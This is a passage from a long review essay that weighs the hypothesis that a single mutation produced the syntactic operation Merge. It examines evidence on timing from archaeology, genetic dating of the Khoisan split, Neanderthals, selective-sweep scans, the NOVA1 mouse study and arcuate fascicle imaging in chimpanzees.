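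Berwick and Chomsky cite an estimate for the roughly 200,000 years between the split from the Neanderthals and the appearance of modern humans. In a population of about 10,000, some 700 beneficial mutations could have occurred in that time, and 14 of them would have reached fixation. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that only one could have become fixed in such a period. But 14 is also fewer than the roughly sixteen fixed mutations that the simulation needs for a total gain of 1, and the 14 would include every other useful change in the body. For a total gain of 0.1, about two would be enough. A gradual history of the larger gain would probably need more time, a higher rate of useful mutations, or mutations that contributed without reaching fixation, a possibility de Boer and colleagues allow.

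Berwick and Chomsky do not appear to have published a reply to the model. The closest they have come is their 2019 comment on Martins and Boeckx, which came out before the final paper. In it, Berwick and Chomsky defend only the single-step claim, which the model does not refute.

The title of the 2020 paper says only that evolutionary dynamics "do not motivate" a single-mutant theory, and the paper's calculations support that claim. The press release about this paper and the one by Martins and Boeckx had a stronger title, *Human language most likely evolved gradually* (University of Barcelona). In it, Boeckx suggests that syntax might have developed from the sound structure of speech, from rapid hand movements, or from simple sequences of words. Any of these histories would need intermediate stages that were useful in themselves. The 2020 model cannot show that such stages existed, because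 it assumes that each mutation was advantageous.

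## Whether the time window was short

Berwick and Chomsky also argue that our ancestors had too little time to acquire Merge through several changes. According to Studdert-Kennedy and Terrace's summary of their book, the mutation occurred between the appearance of the first anatomically modern humans about 200,000 years ago and the spread out of Africa about 60,000 years ago. Bolhuis and colleagues used archaeological evidence to narrow this interval. They set aside stone tools because people can learn to make them by imitation. In their view, the earliest undisputed symbolic objects are shell beads from about 100,000 years ago and engraved plaques from Blombos Cave in South Africa, about 80,000 years old. They concluded that there had "simply not been enough time for large-scale evolutionary changes".

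Berwick and Chomsky cite an estimate that works out at 14 beneficial mutations reaching fixation every 200,000 years. At that rate, about ten would have reached fixation between 200,000 and 60,000 years ago, but only about two between 100,000 and 70,000 years ago. The argument from time therefore works only with the narrower interval, and the case for that interval depends on the beads.

### What symbolic objects can date

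If people need language to make symbolic beads, then language already existed when someone made a bead. The bead's age therefore gives a latest date for the origin of language. Arguing for an earliest date means relying on the absence of older symbolic objects, which is weaker evidence because wood, skins and body paint rarely survive.

Much of the behavior that archaeologists call modern is also older than they once thought. In *The Revolution That Wasn't* (2000), the archaeologists Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks disputed that modern behavior appeared suddenly 40,000 to 50,000 years ago. They showed that stone blades, bone tools, fishing, specialized hunting, long-distance exchange and the use of pigment all occurred in Africa tens of thousands of years earlier. These practices appeared separately, at sites far apart in space and time. McBrearty and Brooks concluded that people in Africa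 had assembled modern behavior gradually and later carried it to other continents.

Their paper weakened Klein's theory of a late mutation more than it weakened the 2014 essay, which already relied on African objects. A gradual record is not evidence for a sudden mutation, but it is compatible with one, because people who all had Merge could still have taken a long time to invent fishing and beads.

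In his review for *Inference*, Boeckx points to claims of symbolic objects up to 500,000 years old, some made by other human species. The best-known object of about that age is a mussel shell from Java with a zigzag scratched into it, presumably by *Homo erectus*. Boeckx says that Berwick and Chomsky must either accept an earlier date for language or explain why only the recent objects count, and that they give no criterion for excluding the older ones.

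One possible criterion for language is regularity. Hauser, Berwick, Chomsky and others argued in *The mystery of language evolution* (2014) that earlier humans improved their tools only sporadically, without the continual innovation typical of people with language. By this criterion, a tradition of making beads may be better evidence than a lone zigzag, because it suggests a shared convention. But Hauser and his colleagues also describe the traces of the earliest *Homo sapiens* as "remarkably archaic", so the criterion would not detect Merge in those people even if they had it.

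The Pirahã of the Amazon show how loosely a people's objects and grammar are connected. Boeckx notes that they have little technology but, according to Chomskyan linguists, fully modern minds. Lieberman uses them to make the opposite point, that they have art even though, by one disputed account, their sentences contain no embedded clauses. On either description, an archaeologist could not work out their syntax from their belongings.

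Merge could have left even fewer traces if, as Berwick and Chomsky believe, it first served private thought. The first people with Merge might have planned better without using symbolic objects such as beads. The oldest such objects therefore cannot establish when Merge arose, which leaves the narrow interval without an earlier limit.

### The earliest split among living people

The later limit has better support. A capacity that all living people share must have existed before their populations separated, unless it spread between them afterwards or evolved more than once. *What is human language, when did it evolve* (2017) uses this reasoning to argue against a genetic change about 40,000 years ago, because people had already dispersed from Africa by then and a new capacity would have had to reach all of them.

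Bolhuis and colleagues go further and treat the lack of group differences as a sign that language arose recently. But the lack of differences shows only that a trait is old enough to be shared by everyone, not that it is recent. All human populations have four-chambered hearts, which are far older than our species.

The ancestors of living people had already divided before some of them spread out of Africa. Geneticists broadly agree that the earliest surviving split separated the ancestors of the Khoisan peoples of southern Africa from everyone else's. Huybregts (2017) inferred that the capacity for language predates this split, which he put at about 125,000 years ago, and argued that people began to speak only after it. His evidence was the distribution of clicks, consonants made by closing the mouth in two places and releasing a pocket of air. All Khoisan groups use clicks, and in his account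 the only others who do are neighbors who borrowed them. He concluded that the Khoisan adopted clicks when they first externalized a language they already had in their minds.

This would explain how Merge could be older than the symbolic objects, but clicks are weak evidence for it. Speakers can add new sounds to an existing language, as Bantu speakers did when they borrowed clicks from their neighbors. The Hadza, Sandawe and Dahalo languages of East Africa also have clicks, so the distribution is less tidy than Huybregts suggests. *No Country for Oldowan Men* (2019) reports another possible influence, a smaller ridge behind the upper teeth, which makes clicks easier to produce and is common among Khoisan groups. All of this is compatible with the ancestors of the Khoisan having spoken before the split.

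Miyagawa, DeSalle and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population 135 thousand years ago*, dated the split using a larger set of fifteen genetic studies published between 2007 and 2023. Three used mitochondrial DNA (inherited from the mother), three used the Y chromosome, and nine used whole genomes. Each study gave an upper and a lower estimate. For the whole-genome studies, the median upper estimate was 162,000 years ago and the median lower estimate was 108,000, giving a midpoint of 135,000. Miyagawa and colleagues concluded that the capacity for language existed by then.

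Tattersall co-wrote both this paper and the 2014 essay, which dated the emergence of the language faculty to between 100,000 and 70,000 years ago. The new paper still dates routine symbolic behavior to 100,000 years ago, and suggests that language triggered it. This leaves about 35,000 years between the latest date by which the capacity could have appeared and its visible effects. If the capacity could go 35,000 years without leaving a regular trace, the archaeological record does not rule out a gap of 100,000 years.

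### How firm the date of 135,000 is

The estimates behind the median differ widely. One whole-genome study put the split between 120,000 and 100,000 years ago, and another between 210,000 and 176,000. These ranges do not overlap, so at least one must be wrong, and a median cannot show which. Science News reported an even older estimate, of roughly 260,000 years ago, for the origin of the San line, part of the Khoisan group. That estimate came from the genome of a boy who lived in South Africa nearly 2,000 years ago.

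The estimates differ partly because they depend on the mutation rate geneticists assume when converting DNA differences into years. Because both lineages mutate, two lineages that separated T years ago have new differences at a fraction of about 2μT of their DNA positions, where μ is the mutation rate per position per year. To estimate T, geneticists subtract the differences that already existed in the ancestral population and divide the rest by 2μ. Halving the assumed mutation rate therefore doubles the estimated age.

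Later mixing is another source of error. It makes two populations look more alike, so an analysis that underestimates it will date their split too recently. *The genomic prehistory of peoples speaking Khoisan* describes deep divergences overlaid by recent gene flow among the Khoisan groups and by mixing with food-producing immigrants.

A claim about the latest possible date should also use the younger end of the range, not the midpoint. If the split could have happened at any time between 162,000 and 108,000 years ago, the argument guarantees only that the capacity for language existed by 108,000 years ago.

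A more serious problem is that populations can keep exchanging genes after they split. The newest of the fifteen studies, from 2023, included the genomes of 44 Nama people from southern Africa and found some gene flow after the split. A strongly favored mutation could have crossed between the groups this way. By the fixation formula, one copy of a dominant mutation with a 10% advantage has about one chance in eleven of taking over a population. If one copy arrived in each generation, the mutation would take hold after about eleven generations on average, or roughly 300 years. Merge could therefore have arisen after the split and still have become universal.

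This would make Berwick and Chomsky's date of about 80,000 years ago tenable, but it would also mean that the ancestors of some living people, possibly the Khoisan, lacked Merge until migrants brought it to them. Yet several of the early objects that supposedly reveal language, including those from Blombos Cave, come from southern Africa.

The genetic argument is also not specific to language. *Musical capacity was present in Homo sapiens 135 thousand years ago* (2026) applies it to music and gets the same date, and it would give that date for any inherited capacity that all living people share. The argument cannot show how much earlier the capacity arose, or whether it arose in one step. Miyagawa told MIT News that language probably began as a private cognitive system before 135,000 years ago and became a means of communication "relatively quickly", but he called this a guess.

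An attempt to date language from its sounds is even less precise. *Dating the Origin of Language Using Phonemic Diversity* (2012) assumes that languages slowly gain phonemes, the sounds that distinguish words. No one knows how many phonemes the first language had. If it had 11, the smallest number in any known language, the estimates range from 232,000 to 156,000 years ago. If it had 29, the median today, they range from 163,000 to 75,000 years ago.

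### One small group or many connected ones

*Wandering tales* (2013) quotes Chomsky as placing the mutation "within some small group from which we are all descended". Research increasingly points to a more complicated history of human origins. In *Did Our Species Evolve in Subdivided Populations across Africa, and Why Does It Matter?* (2018), Eleanor Scerri and colleagues argued that our ancestors lived in many groups across Africa. Deserts and forests kept these groups apart for long periods, and changes in climate brought some of them back together. Fossils from different regions combine modern and older features in different ways, which would be surprising if all modern features had spread from one place.

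The 2023 genetic study reached a similar conclusion. In its best-fitting models, today's Africans descend from two or more ancestral populations that differed only slightly and exchanged genes for hundreds of thousands of years. The earliest split between the ancestors of present-day populations occurred between 135,000 and 120,000 years ago, long after this exchange had begun.

Such a history does not rule out a single mutation. The first person with Merge could have belonged to one of the groups, and migrants could have carried the mutation to the others. But because people today descend from more than one group, the mutation had to enter each population and spread there to become universal, which takes longer than reaching fixation in a single group of 1,500 people. Chomsky's phrase "from which we are all descended" does not solve this problem. Over 100,000 years, family trees overlap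 so much that almost any ancient group with living descendants is ancestral to everyone, although most people carry few or none of its genes.

Syntax could also have evolved in several steps if populations were connected. One group might have acquired a better memory and another a new way of combining words, and their descendants could have inherited both. Martins and Boeckx use this kind of model to argue against Berwick and Chomsky, though it shows only that such a history was possible.

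Martins and Boeckx also point out that people left Africa more than once, beginning around 120,000 years ago. This matters less for dating Merge, because a migration sets a latest date only if the migrants have living descendants, and the later dispersal appears to account for most or all of the ancestry of people outside Africa.

### Whether Neanderthals had language

The window would be much longer if Neanderthals had language. Dediu and Levinson (2013), in *On the antiquity of language*, argue from genetics, fossils, archaeology and linguistics that Neanderthals had something like modern speech and language. The simplest explanation would be that Neanderthals and modern humans both inherited it from their common ancestor, about half a million years ago. Language would then be five to ten times as old as the usual estimates of 50,000 to 100,000 years.

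Some of the best evidence concerns speech. A Neanderthal skeleton from Kebara Cave in Israel included a hyoid, a small bone in the throat that supports the tongue. It closely resembles a modern one, and a study of its internal structure supports the view that Neanderthals spoke. Bolhuis and colleagues answer that the ability to speak is not enough for language, and that the bone alone doesn't show where it sat in the neck. Good hearing doesn't settle the matter either, because chimpanzees can also hear the frequencies of speech.

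In his reply to the 2014 essay, Lieberman argued more broadly that language evolved over millions of years and that our common ancestor with the apes probably already had words and simple syntax. In his view, mutations over the last 500,000 years then improved the brain circuits that control both movement and language. He argued that Neanderthals could not have passed on their skills without language. Their Levallois technique required them to shape a stone core that looked nothing like the finished tool and then strike the tool from it, which he compared to mixing a cake before baking it. They also made clothing, used fire and buried their dead.

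Bolhuis, Tattersall and colleagues (2015) replied in *Language: UG or Not to Be, That Is the Question* that Lieberman had confused language with speech. They cited an experiment in which people learned the Levallois technique without spoken instruction. They also took the long periods in which stone tools hardly changed as evidence that early humans lacked language.

The experiment counters Lieberman's claim about teaching, but its subjects were modern people who already had Merge. If Merge is mainly an instrument of thought, as Bolhuis and colleagues believe, the subjects could have used it silently to plan each blow, so the experiment cannot show that someone without Merge could have learned the technique. The slow change in tools is also ambiguous evidence, because small, scattered groups might have lost inventions as often as they made them.

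The two sides also draw opposite conclusions from the human throat. Our low larynx makes choking more likely. Lieberman infers that natural selection would have preserved it only if our ancestors already had brains capable of speech, so speech must be older than modern anatomy. Bolhuis and colleagues reply that this anatomy came before language, so the ability to express language cannot have made up for the risk. But they assume here that language arose late, so their reply cannot be evidence that it did. Lieberman's inference is more useful for dating speech, though it isn't evidence about Merge either.

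Neanderthals probably had some form of speech, but the evidence doesn't show whether they had syntax. Even proof that they did would not show that syntax originated half a million years ago. In *The humanity of a new Denisovan*, the paleoanthropologist John Hawks describes a large influx of African genes into Neanderthal groups sometime before 250,000 years ago. It accounts for about 6% of later Neanderthal genomes and for all their known mitochondrial and Y-chromosome lineages. If Merge already existed in Africa, Neanderthals might have acquired it this way.

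### Dates that remain possible

The table applies the rate that Berwick and Chomsky cite, 14 fixed beneficial mutations per 200,000 years, to different assumed dates. The numbers are rough because the calculation holds population size and the supply of useful mutations constant.

| When Merge arose | Years ago | Length in years | Beneficial mutations fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the first beads and the dispersal, as in the 2014 essay | 100,000 to 70,000 | 30,000 | about 2 |
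| Between modern anatomy and the dispersal, as in *Why Only Us* | 200,000 to 60,000 | 140,000 | about 10 |
| Between modern anatomy and the Khoisan split | 230,000 to 135,000 | 95,000 | about 7 |
| Between the Neanderthal and Khoisan splits | 500,000 to 135,000 | 365,000 | about 26 |
| Between early *Homo erectus* and the common ancestor with Neanderthals | 2 million to 500,000 | 1.5 million | about 105 |

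If only modern humans had Merge, the easiest window to defend is the interval between the Neanderthal and Khoisan splits. Starting the window when modern anatomy appeared would require a reason to think that Merge came after the modern skeleton, and neither skeletal remains nor beads provide one. A date as late as 80,000 years ago remains possible if later contact spread the mutation to every population. A date of 50,000 years ago is much harder to defend, since the mutation would have had to spread to people who had already left Africa.

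A single mutation could have occurred at any time in these intervals, so the dates do not refute the single-mutation hypothesis, but they remove most of the support it drew from a lack of time. Even the narrowest interval would limit only the changes that happened within it, and Berwick and Chomsky accept that many evolutionary steps came before Merge. The mutations behind those steps could have spread over hundreds of thousands of years.

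## What genomes and brains show

If a single mutation gave rise to Merge, all or nearly all living people should carry it. Archaic humans such as Neanderthals should lack it, unless they had Merge too. The mutation should also have arisen within the proposed window, and it should affect how the brain grows or how its parts connect. Geneticists can check the first two predictions directly, because they have sequenced the DNA of many thousands of living people and a few archaic humans. They can only estimate a mutation's age, and finding out what it does to the brain is harder still.

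### Mutations that only modern humans have

*A catalog of single nucleotide changes distinguishing modern humans from archaic hominins* (Kuhlwilm and Boeckx, 2019) compares the genomes of living people with those of two Neanderthals and one Denisovan, a member of another extinct human group. It lists positions where the archaic genomes have the older DNA letter and people today have a new one. An earlier count found 31,389 positions where everyone today seemed to have the new letter. Data from thousands more people showed that some still have the old letter at many of these positions, which reduced the number to 12,027. Only 42 of the remaining changes alter a protein, and they occur in 36 genes.

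The mutation for Merge need not be in any of the 36 genes that researchers could examine one by one. Nearly all the fixed changes lie outside the parts of genes that code for proteins, including 1,952 in stretches that may regulate genes. If the mutation altered an enhancer, as Berwick and Chomsky suggest, it would be among those 1,952.

Complete fixation may also be too strict a requirement. If 99.5% of gene copies have the new letter, about one person in 40,000 has the old letter in both copies. That person would lack Merge if the new letter were responsible for it, but doctors might not have recognized such a rare condition. Kuhlwilm and Boeckx found 29,358 positions above this frequency. They also listed changes with a frequency of at least 90%, but a mutation near that cutoff is a poor candidate because about one person in a hundred would lack Merge, which someone would have noticed.

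A mutation that produced Merge might not be in the catalog. Kuhlwilm and Boeckx included only changes to single letters of DNA, so they left out duplicated, deleted and rearranged stretches. Their data covered about 1.8 billion of the genome's roughly 3 billion positions. Their sample of archaic humans was also small, at three individuals. The catalog lists two fixed protein changes in the gene CASC5, now usually known as KNL1, but *The evolutionary history of human spindle genes includes back-and-forth gene flow* reports a modern-human-like version of this gene in Neanderthals. A mutation that looks unique to modern humans may therefore have reached some of their relatives.

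The genes with protein changes are not clearly linked to language. Kuhlwilm and Boeckx found no standard category of gene function overrepresented among them. Some of the genes help brain cells divide, and others help nerve fibers grow. One of the 36, NCOA6, lies in a region where selection may have acted about 150,000 years ago, which would fit the hypothesis. But the gene is associated with the age of puberty and how the placenta works, although Kuhlwilm and Boeckx also list it among genes that influence behavior. Even a universal mutation with the right date may therefore have nothing to do with syntax.

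Kuhlwilm and Boeckx think that many human traits result from cumulative changes rather than a single one. *Temporal mapping of derived high-frequency gene variants supports the mosaic nature*, which draws on their catalog, supports a mosaic history of our species, in which different features changed at different times. Both views are reasonable, but a list of mutations cannot show that none of them was enough to produce Merge, because nobody knows what most of them do. A single mutation could still have produced one of these features. Boeckx also co-wrote the papers against the single-mutation hypothesis by Martins and Boeckx and by de Boer and colleagues, so his opinion here isn't independent of theirs.

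### The search for a sweep

A mutation that spreads quickly leaves a trace in the DNA around it. Children inherit chromosomes in long pieces, so the first bearer's descendants inherit the neighboring letters along with the mutation. When the mutation reaches fixation, everyone has nearly the same stretch of DNA around it, copied from one ancestor. Geneticists call this a selective sweep. *Leveraging ancient DNA to uncover signals of natural selection in Europe* gives the expected width of the stretch, in DNA letters, as

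s / (r × ln(N·s)).

Here r is the rate, per letter per generation, at which paired chromosomes exchange pieces (recombination). With N = 10,000 and r = 10⁻⁸, a mutation with a 10% advantage would carry about 1.4 million letters with it, and one with a 1% advantage about 220,000. If the single-mutation hypothesis is right, the mutation should therefore have left a trace that was at first very easy to see.

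Mallick, Li and colleagues (2016), in *The Simons Genome Diversity Project*, looked for such traces in 300 genomes from 142 populations, to test whether one or a few mutations affecting the brain had swept through humanity shortly before 50,000 years ago, as Klein's theory requires. They first searched for places in the genome where the Khoisan and all other living people are similar but differ strongly from archaic humans, and found no clear outliers. They then estimated how long ago pairs of chromosomes had a common ancestor at each place. Where a mutation had swept through at that time, nearly all pairs should have a common ancestor within the last 100,000 years, but the highest proportion they found anywhere was 68%.

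This is good evidence against a sweep 50,000 years ago. It also counts against Berwick and Chomsky's date of about 80,000 years ago, since a sweep then would also have given most pairs a common ancestor within the last 100,000 years. But Mallick and colleagues warn that their first scan had "imperfect power", and they could not apply it to parts of the genome where the data were unreliable. They could have missed a late sweep, though probably not one as wide as a 10% advantage implies.

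Older sweeps are much harder to detect because new mutations gradually make the swept stretch diverse again. Suppose the mutation rate is 1.45 × 10⁻⁸ per letter per generation and a generation lasts 29 years. Two copies of a stretch that had a common ancestor 80,000 years ago then differ at about 8 letters in every 100,000. After 300,000 years they differ at about 30, and after 600,000 years at about 60. Two people typically differ at about 100 letters in 100,000, and many ordinary stretches have fewer differences by chance, so an old sweep eventually stops standing out.

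Peyrégne, Boyle and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting ancient positive selection in humans using extended lineage sorting*, compared how far back different methods can reach:

| Evidence of selection | Period in which it works |
|---|---|
| Unusually many changes that affect how a gene works | Millions of years, often with repeated selection |
| Unusually little diversity around a mutation | During a sweep or soon after; no trace expected beyond 250,000 years |
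| Living groups similar to each other but different from archaic humans (the first scan by Mallick and colleagues) | Up to about 150,000 years, with little power beyond 200,000 |
| Long stretches where archaic humans fall outside all modern variation | Up to about 600,000 years for a sufficiently strong sweep |

Peyrégne and colleagues designed the last method themselves. In about a tenth of the genome, all the modern people they modeled are more closely related to each other than any of them is to Neanderthals or Denisovans. Stretches like this can arise by chance, but they are usually short because recombination has had time to break them up. A long stretch suggests that one version spread quickly, in what is called a selective sweep. In simulations of mutations with a 0.5% advantage, the method found about two-thirds of the sweeps, including those that began 600,000 years ago, with very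 few false positives.

Peyrégne and colleagues applied the method to 185 African genomes and found 81 candidate regions, or 314 under a looser criterion. Many sweeps may therefore have occurred in the period when Merge could have arisen, and the failure to find a recent one is only weak evidence against an origin more than 200,000 years ago.

The candidates include two genes that work together, SLIT2 and ROBO2, whose proteins guide growing nerve fibers. Other researchers have linked ROBO2 to vocabulary growth in children, to dyslexia and to vocal learning in birds. ROBO2 also lies in a long stretch of the genome where people outside Africa have no Neanderthal or Denisovan DNA. One might expect such a gap around a mutation for Merge, because anyone who inherited the Neanderthal version from both parents would have lacked Merge. Only five of the 81 regions lie in such gaps, so checking for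 them could help narrow the search. But if selection favored changes in both SLIT2 and ROBO2, that would fit a history of several mutations better than one.

### The NOVA1 mice

In *A humanized NOVA1 splicing factor alters mouse vocal communications*, Tajima, Vargas and colleagues (2025) studied one candidate, the gene NOVA1, by putting the human version into mice. NOVA1 codes for a protein that helps nerve cells process RNA, the molecule that carries a gene's instructions. At position 197 of the protein, Neanderthals, Denisovans and most other mammals have the amino acid isoleucine, while nearly all living people have valine. Tajima and colleagues found the older version in only six of 650,058 human sequences.

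They edited the mouse gene so that its protein also had valine at this position. The edited mice grew normally, and the altered protein attached to RNA as well as the original did. But the edit changed splicing, in which cells cut out some sections of RNA and join the rest. In the midbrain, it affected the splicing of four of the 22 genes associated with vocal behavior, when about one would be expected by chance.

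The edited mice also sounded different. Young mice make ultrasonic calls when separated from their mothers. The edited pups called about as often as ordinary pups, but their simplest calls were quieter, and a larger share of some types of call with sudden jumps in pitch reached high frequencies. When courting females, edited adult males made longer, lower-pitched simple calls than ordinary males, and their highest calls with pitch jumps varied more in frequency. When Tajima and colleagues played recordings of edited and ordinary pups to mother mice from two loudspeakers, the mothers showed no preference.

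These results are not evidence of syntax. Pitch, loudness and length are properties of sound, which Berwick and Chomsky would assign to externalization. Tajima and colleagues did not test whether the mice combined calls into units or whether the grouping of calls affected their meaning. They suggest only that the human version may have contributed to spoken language. Even that is uncertain, because mouse calls are very different from speech and other mice may not notice the change.

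The genetic details also fit the single-mutation hypothesis poorly. Pups with one edited copy of the gene made calls partway between those of ordinary pups and pups with two edited copies, whereas a single copy of a mutation for Merge would need to have the full effect. Tajima and colleagues estimated the selection coefficient of the human version at 0.00082, less than a hundredth of the 10% advantage that Berwick and Chomsky discuss. A new mutation with an advantage that small has only about a one or two in 1,000 chance of spreading to everyone. The evidence that selection favored the human version at all is modest, because Tajima and colleagues tried several tests and one gave a p-value of 0.046.

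The six human sequences with the older version could provide a more direct test. If someone with two old copies uses grammar normally, the change in NOVA1 cannot be the mutation that produced Merge. But the samples are anonymous, so Tajima and colleagues could not learn how those people speak.

The gene FOXP2 was once a more famous candidate. Damage to it causes severe speech defects, and two changes in its protein seemed to have spread through our species within the last 200,000 years. Researchers stopped treating it as a recent language mutation after the same two changes were found in Neanderthals and Denisovans, and *No Evidence for Recent Selection at FOXP2* (Atkinson, 2018) rejected the claim of a recent sweep.

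### A pathway between Broca's area and the temporal lobe

In *Why Only Us*, Berwick and Chomsky also propose a physical change that could have made Merge possible. Bundles of nerve fibers connect Broca's area with the temporal lobe, where the brain does much of its word processing. Some bundles take a lower route. Others, chiefly the arcuate fascicle, take an upper route that arches over a deep fold in the brain. They suggest that the two routes must form a complete ring before syntax can work, and that a small amount of new wiring could have closed the ring in our ancestors.

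The evidence cited for this proposal comes from newborns and macaques. Brain imaging of newborns shows an upper connection from the temporal lobe to a region that controls movement, but the connection to Broca's area matures later. Macaques appear to have a gap in the ring of connections. The proposal is attractive because it names a specific connection that would be missing in creatures without syntax and present in those with it.

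The evidence from newborns is weak, though. Newborns also lack words, and many parts of their brains are immature, so the late development of one pathway cannot show that syntax depends on it. The pathway may also be immature at birth rather than missing. *Language ability in preterm children is associated with arcuate fasciculi microstructure* reports a link between children's language and the fine structure of the arcuate fascicle around their due dates, so researchers could already measure the pathway at that age.

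Macaques are distant relatives whose ancestors separated from ours roughly 25 million years ago. Chimpanzees are much closer, and earlier studies of them seemed to support a sharp difference between their brains and ours. In humans, the arcuate fascicle reaches both the superior temporal gyrus, a ridge at the top of the temporal lobe, and the middle temporal gyrus below it. The connection to the middle gyrus supports word meaning and syntax. *A comprehensive atlas of white matter tracts in the chimpanzee* found that the chimpanzee arcuate fascicle stopped at the superior gyrus.

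Becker, Eichner and colleagues (2025), in *Long arcuate fascicle in wild and captive chimpanzees*, looked again with scans up to 46 times more detailed. They examined the brains of 20 chimpanzees that had died in the wild, in sanctuaries or in zoos, and found a connection to the middle temporal gyrus in all 20, though it was much weaker than in humans. In the left hemisphere, the chimpanzees' connection to the superior temporal gyrus was about 14 times stronger than the one to the middle temporal gyrus, while in humans the connection to the middle temporal gyrus was about six times stronger. They found no connection to the middle temporal gyrus in a macaque. They concluded that human evolution probably strengthened an existing connection instead of creating one.

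These scans detect fibers indirectly, from the movement of water in the tissue, so they can show connections that do not exist. When Becker and colleagues first traced the fibers by a stricter method, they found the lower connection in only nine of 39 hemispheres. A later analysis with a strict method and standardized brain regions supported their main result, which makes it less likely that the result is purely an artifact.

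Marmosets, which are small South American monkeys, have an upper connection between the temporal lobe and a frontal area that corresponds to part of Broca's area. *Evolutionary Convergence of the Arcuate Fasciculus in Marmosets and Humans* shows this using tracers, substances that travel along nerve fibers. Neither marmosets nor chimpanzees show any sign of Merge, so a connection along this route cannot be sufficient for it.

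Berwick and Chomsky could reply that syntax requires a sufficiently strong connection, or one that ends in exactly the right part of Broca's area. The first reply would change their proposal considerably, because adding a missing connection sounds like a single event, but an existing one can strengthen gradually through many mutations. A single mutation could still have taken it past some threshold. The second reply is also possible, but testing it would require comparing exactly where the fibers end in humans and chimpanzees.

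Part of the difference between humans and chimpanzees may come from experience. Eight of nine zoo chimpanzees had a stronger lower connection on the left, as most people do, but only two of six wild chimpanzees did. Becker and colleagues had too few animals to test this difference statistically. If the pattern is real, living among humans may affect the pathway, and using language could account for some of its strength in people.

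### Can one mutation produce a new behavior?

Martins and Boeckx object more generally that they know of "not a single case of a novel behavior arising from a single genetic mutation". This would be a strong reason to doubt the hypothesis if it were true of all animals, but some cases come close to contradicting it.

In horses, a single mutation altered a nerve circuit and made new patterns of movement possible. Most horses can walk, trot and gallop, but some breeds can also pace, moving both legs on one side together, or use other smooth gaits. In 2012 Lisa Andersson and her colleagues traced much of this difference to a one-letter change in the gene DMRT3. They found that in mice the gene helps form the spinal cord circuits that coordinate the legs.

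Mario de Bono and Cornelia Bargmann reported in 1998 that a difference of one amino acid in a receptor affects whether the small worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* feeds alone or gathers in groups. This is a weaker counterexample because it involves a choice between two things that worms already do. The horses did gain an ability, using the legs, muscles and most of the nerve circuits they already had. Berwick and Chomsky similarly suppose that Merge used older systems for thought and sound.

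The horse mutation is still a poor model for the origin of Merge. It cuts a protein short, so it probably disrupts part of a circuit that normally restricts how the legs move. Breeders then spread it because they liked the result. Removing a restriction on movement is probably much easier than creating a procedure for building nested structures. The case shows that Martins and Boeckx's statement is too sweeping, but gives little reason to expect that one mutation could produce syntax.

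Martins and Boeckx also point out that each important gene is only one part of a network. DMRT3 is part of a network too, yet a change in that one gene determines whether a horse can pace. A single mutation can therefore explain why one animal has a trait and another does not, even when the trait depends on hundreds of genes.

The most convincing evidence that one mutation completed Merge would be a family in which some people inherited the pre-mutation version of one gene from both parents, knew many words and reasoned well in other ways, but could not put one phrase inside another. Researchers would then need to show that the pre-mutation version caused the difficulty, since damage to a gene can disrupt an ability that many other genes helped to build.

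## Whether one new operation explains the human advantage

Even if a single mutation produced Merge, it would probably have spread only if it helped the people who had it. Berwick and Chomsky think it helped them in their private thinking, by allowing its first bearer to combine concepts our ancestors already had into structured thoughts. Chomsky says in Rozenberg Quarterly's *Noam Chomsky On The Evolution* that such thoughts enter into "reflection, inference, planning and other mental processes", and that people can also communicate them once they externalize them. With Merge, someone who might otherwise have thought only of a herd, a river and waiting could have planned to wait by the river unless the herd that left yesterday came back.

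The single-mutation hypothesis requires that Merge was used for thought before communication, because the first person with the mutation could not talk to anyone else who had it. This sequence also keeps the genetic change small, since the mutation did not need to supply word order, case or agreement.

### Evidence that Merge first served thought

The simplest evidence that language began as a tool for thought is that people use it mostly to talk to themselves. Berwick and Chomsky write that it takes "an enormous act of will" to stop. But English speakers talk to themselves in English, with English word order and often with imagined sounds. Berwick and Chomsky assign word order and sound to externalization, which they say came later, so inner speech as people experience it already includes much of externalization. Inner speech could have begun as conversation that people learned to hold silently.

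Berwick and Chomsky's better argument concerns silent copies. In "Guess what John is eating", speakers save effort by not pronouncing a second "what" after "eating", but listeners have to work out where the missing word belongs, which is also hard for computer programs that analyze sentences. Berwick and Chomsky say that all languages favor efficient computation over ease of understanding, and they infer that language evolved for thought.

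The silent copies show that languages are not designed only for the listener's convenience, but a good communication system also has to be easy on speakers. Leaving out a word that listeners can usually restore is a reasonable compromise. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, make a similar point about ambiguity, which Chomsky also regards as a defect in a communication system. Ambiguity lets speakers reuse short words and leave out what listeners already know. They add that our thoughts don't seem ambiguous, so a language made for thinking should have no ambiguity.

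Berwick and Chomsky also point out that sign languages have much the same structure as spoken ones, and that children learn both in the same stages. They compare the gene FOXP2 to something that helps build a computer's printer, not its central processor. These points support separating syntax from speech, but don't show that people thought with Merge before they communicated with it, since an abstract system could have evolved for communication by both voice and hand.

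The account also has to explain what the first person with Merge combined. Studdert-Kennedy and Terrace accept that adults may use language mainly for thinking, but they argue that Merge would have been useless before people had spoken words. They prefer Bickerton's later proposal that *Homo erectus* scavengers needed to tell their group about a carcass the others could not see. Talking about absent things would then have given people concepts that did not depend on their immediate surroundings.

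Gontier (2017), in *Placing universal grammar on the agenda of evolutionary linguistics?*, is more sympathetic to Berwick and Chomsky and defends their view that evolution can be rapid. She objects, however, that a word enters a community's vocabulary only when people learn it from one another, and that Berwick and Chomsky never explain why communication became secondary. They can reply that Merge combined concepts, not words. But they call the origin of distinctively human concepts a mystery, so in their account the first person with Merge also depended on another novelty.

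### Reasoning without language

Fedorenko and colleagues ask whether people today need language to think. They begin with the language network, a set of areas in the left frontal and temporal lobes. It responds more strongly to sentences than to lists of words, and more strongly to words than to nonsense words, so it seems to process both grammar and meaning. It responds to speech, writing and sign, and is active when people produce language as well as when they understand it. They identify it with the narrow language faculty that Hauser, Chomsky and Fitch described in 2002. If Merge operates in one part of the brain, this network is the obvious place to look.

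In brain scans, the network is largely inactive while people do arithmetic, solve logic problems, read computer code or work out what someone else believes. Other networks are active instead.

Fedorenko and colleagues also rely on evidence from people with severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. Some of these people have great difficulty with words and grammar, yet can do mathematics, reason about causes and understand other people's beliefs. In a 2005 study they cite, Rosemary Varley and her colleagues found that three men with severe grammatical problems could still solve calculations with brackets. Grouping changes the answer in such calculations, just as it changes the meaning of "old men and women". For example, 36 ÷ (3 × 2) is 6, but (36 ÷ 3) × 2 is 24.

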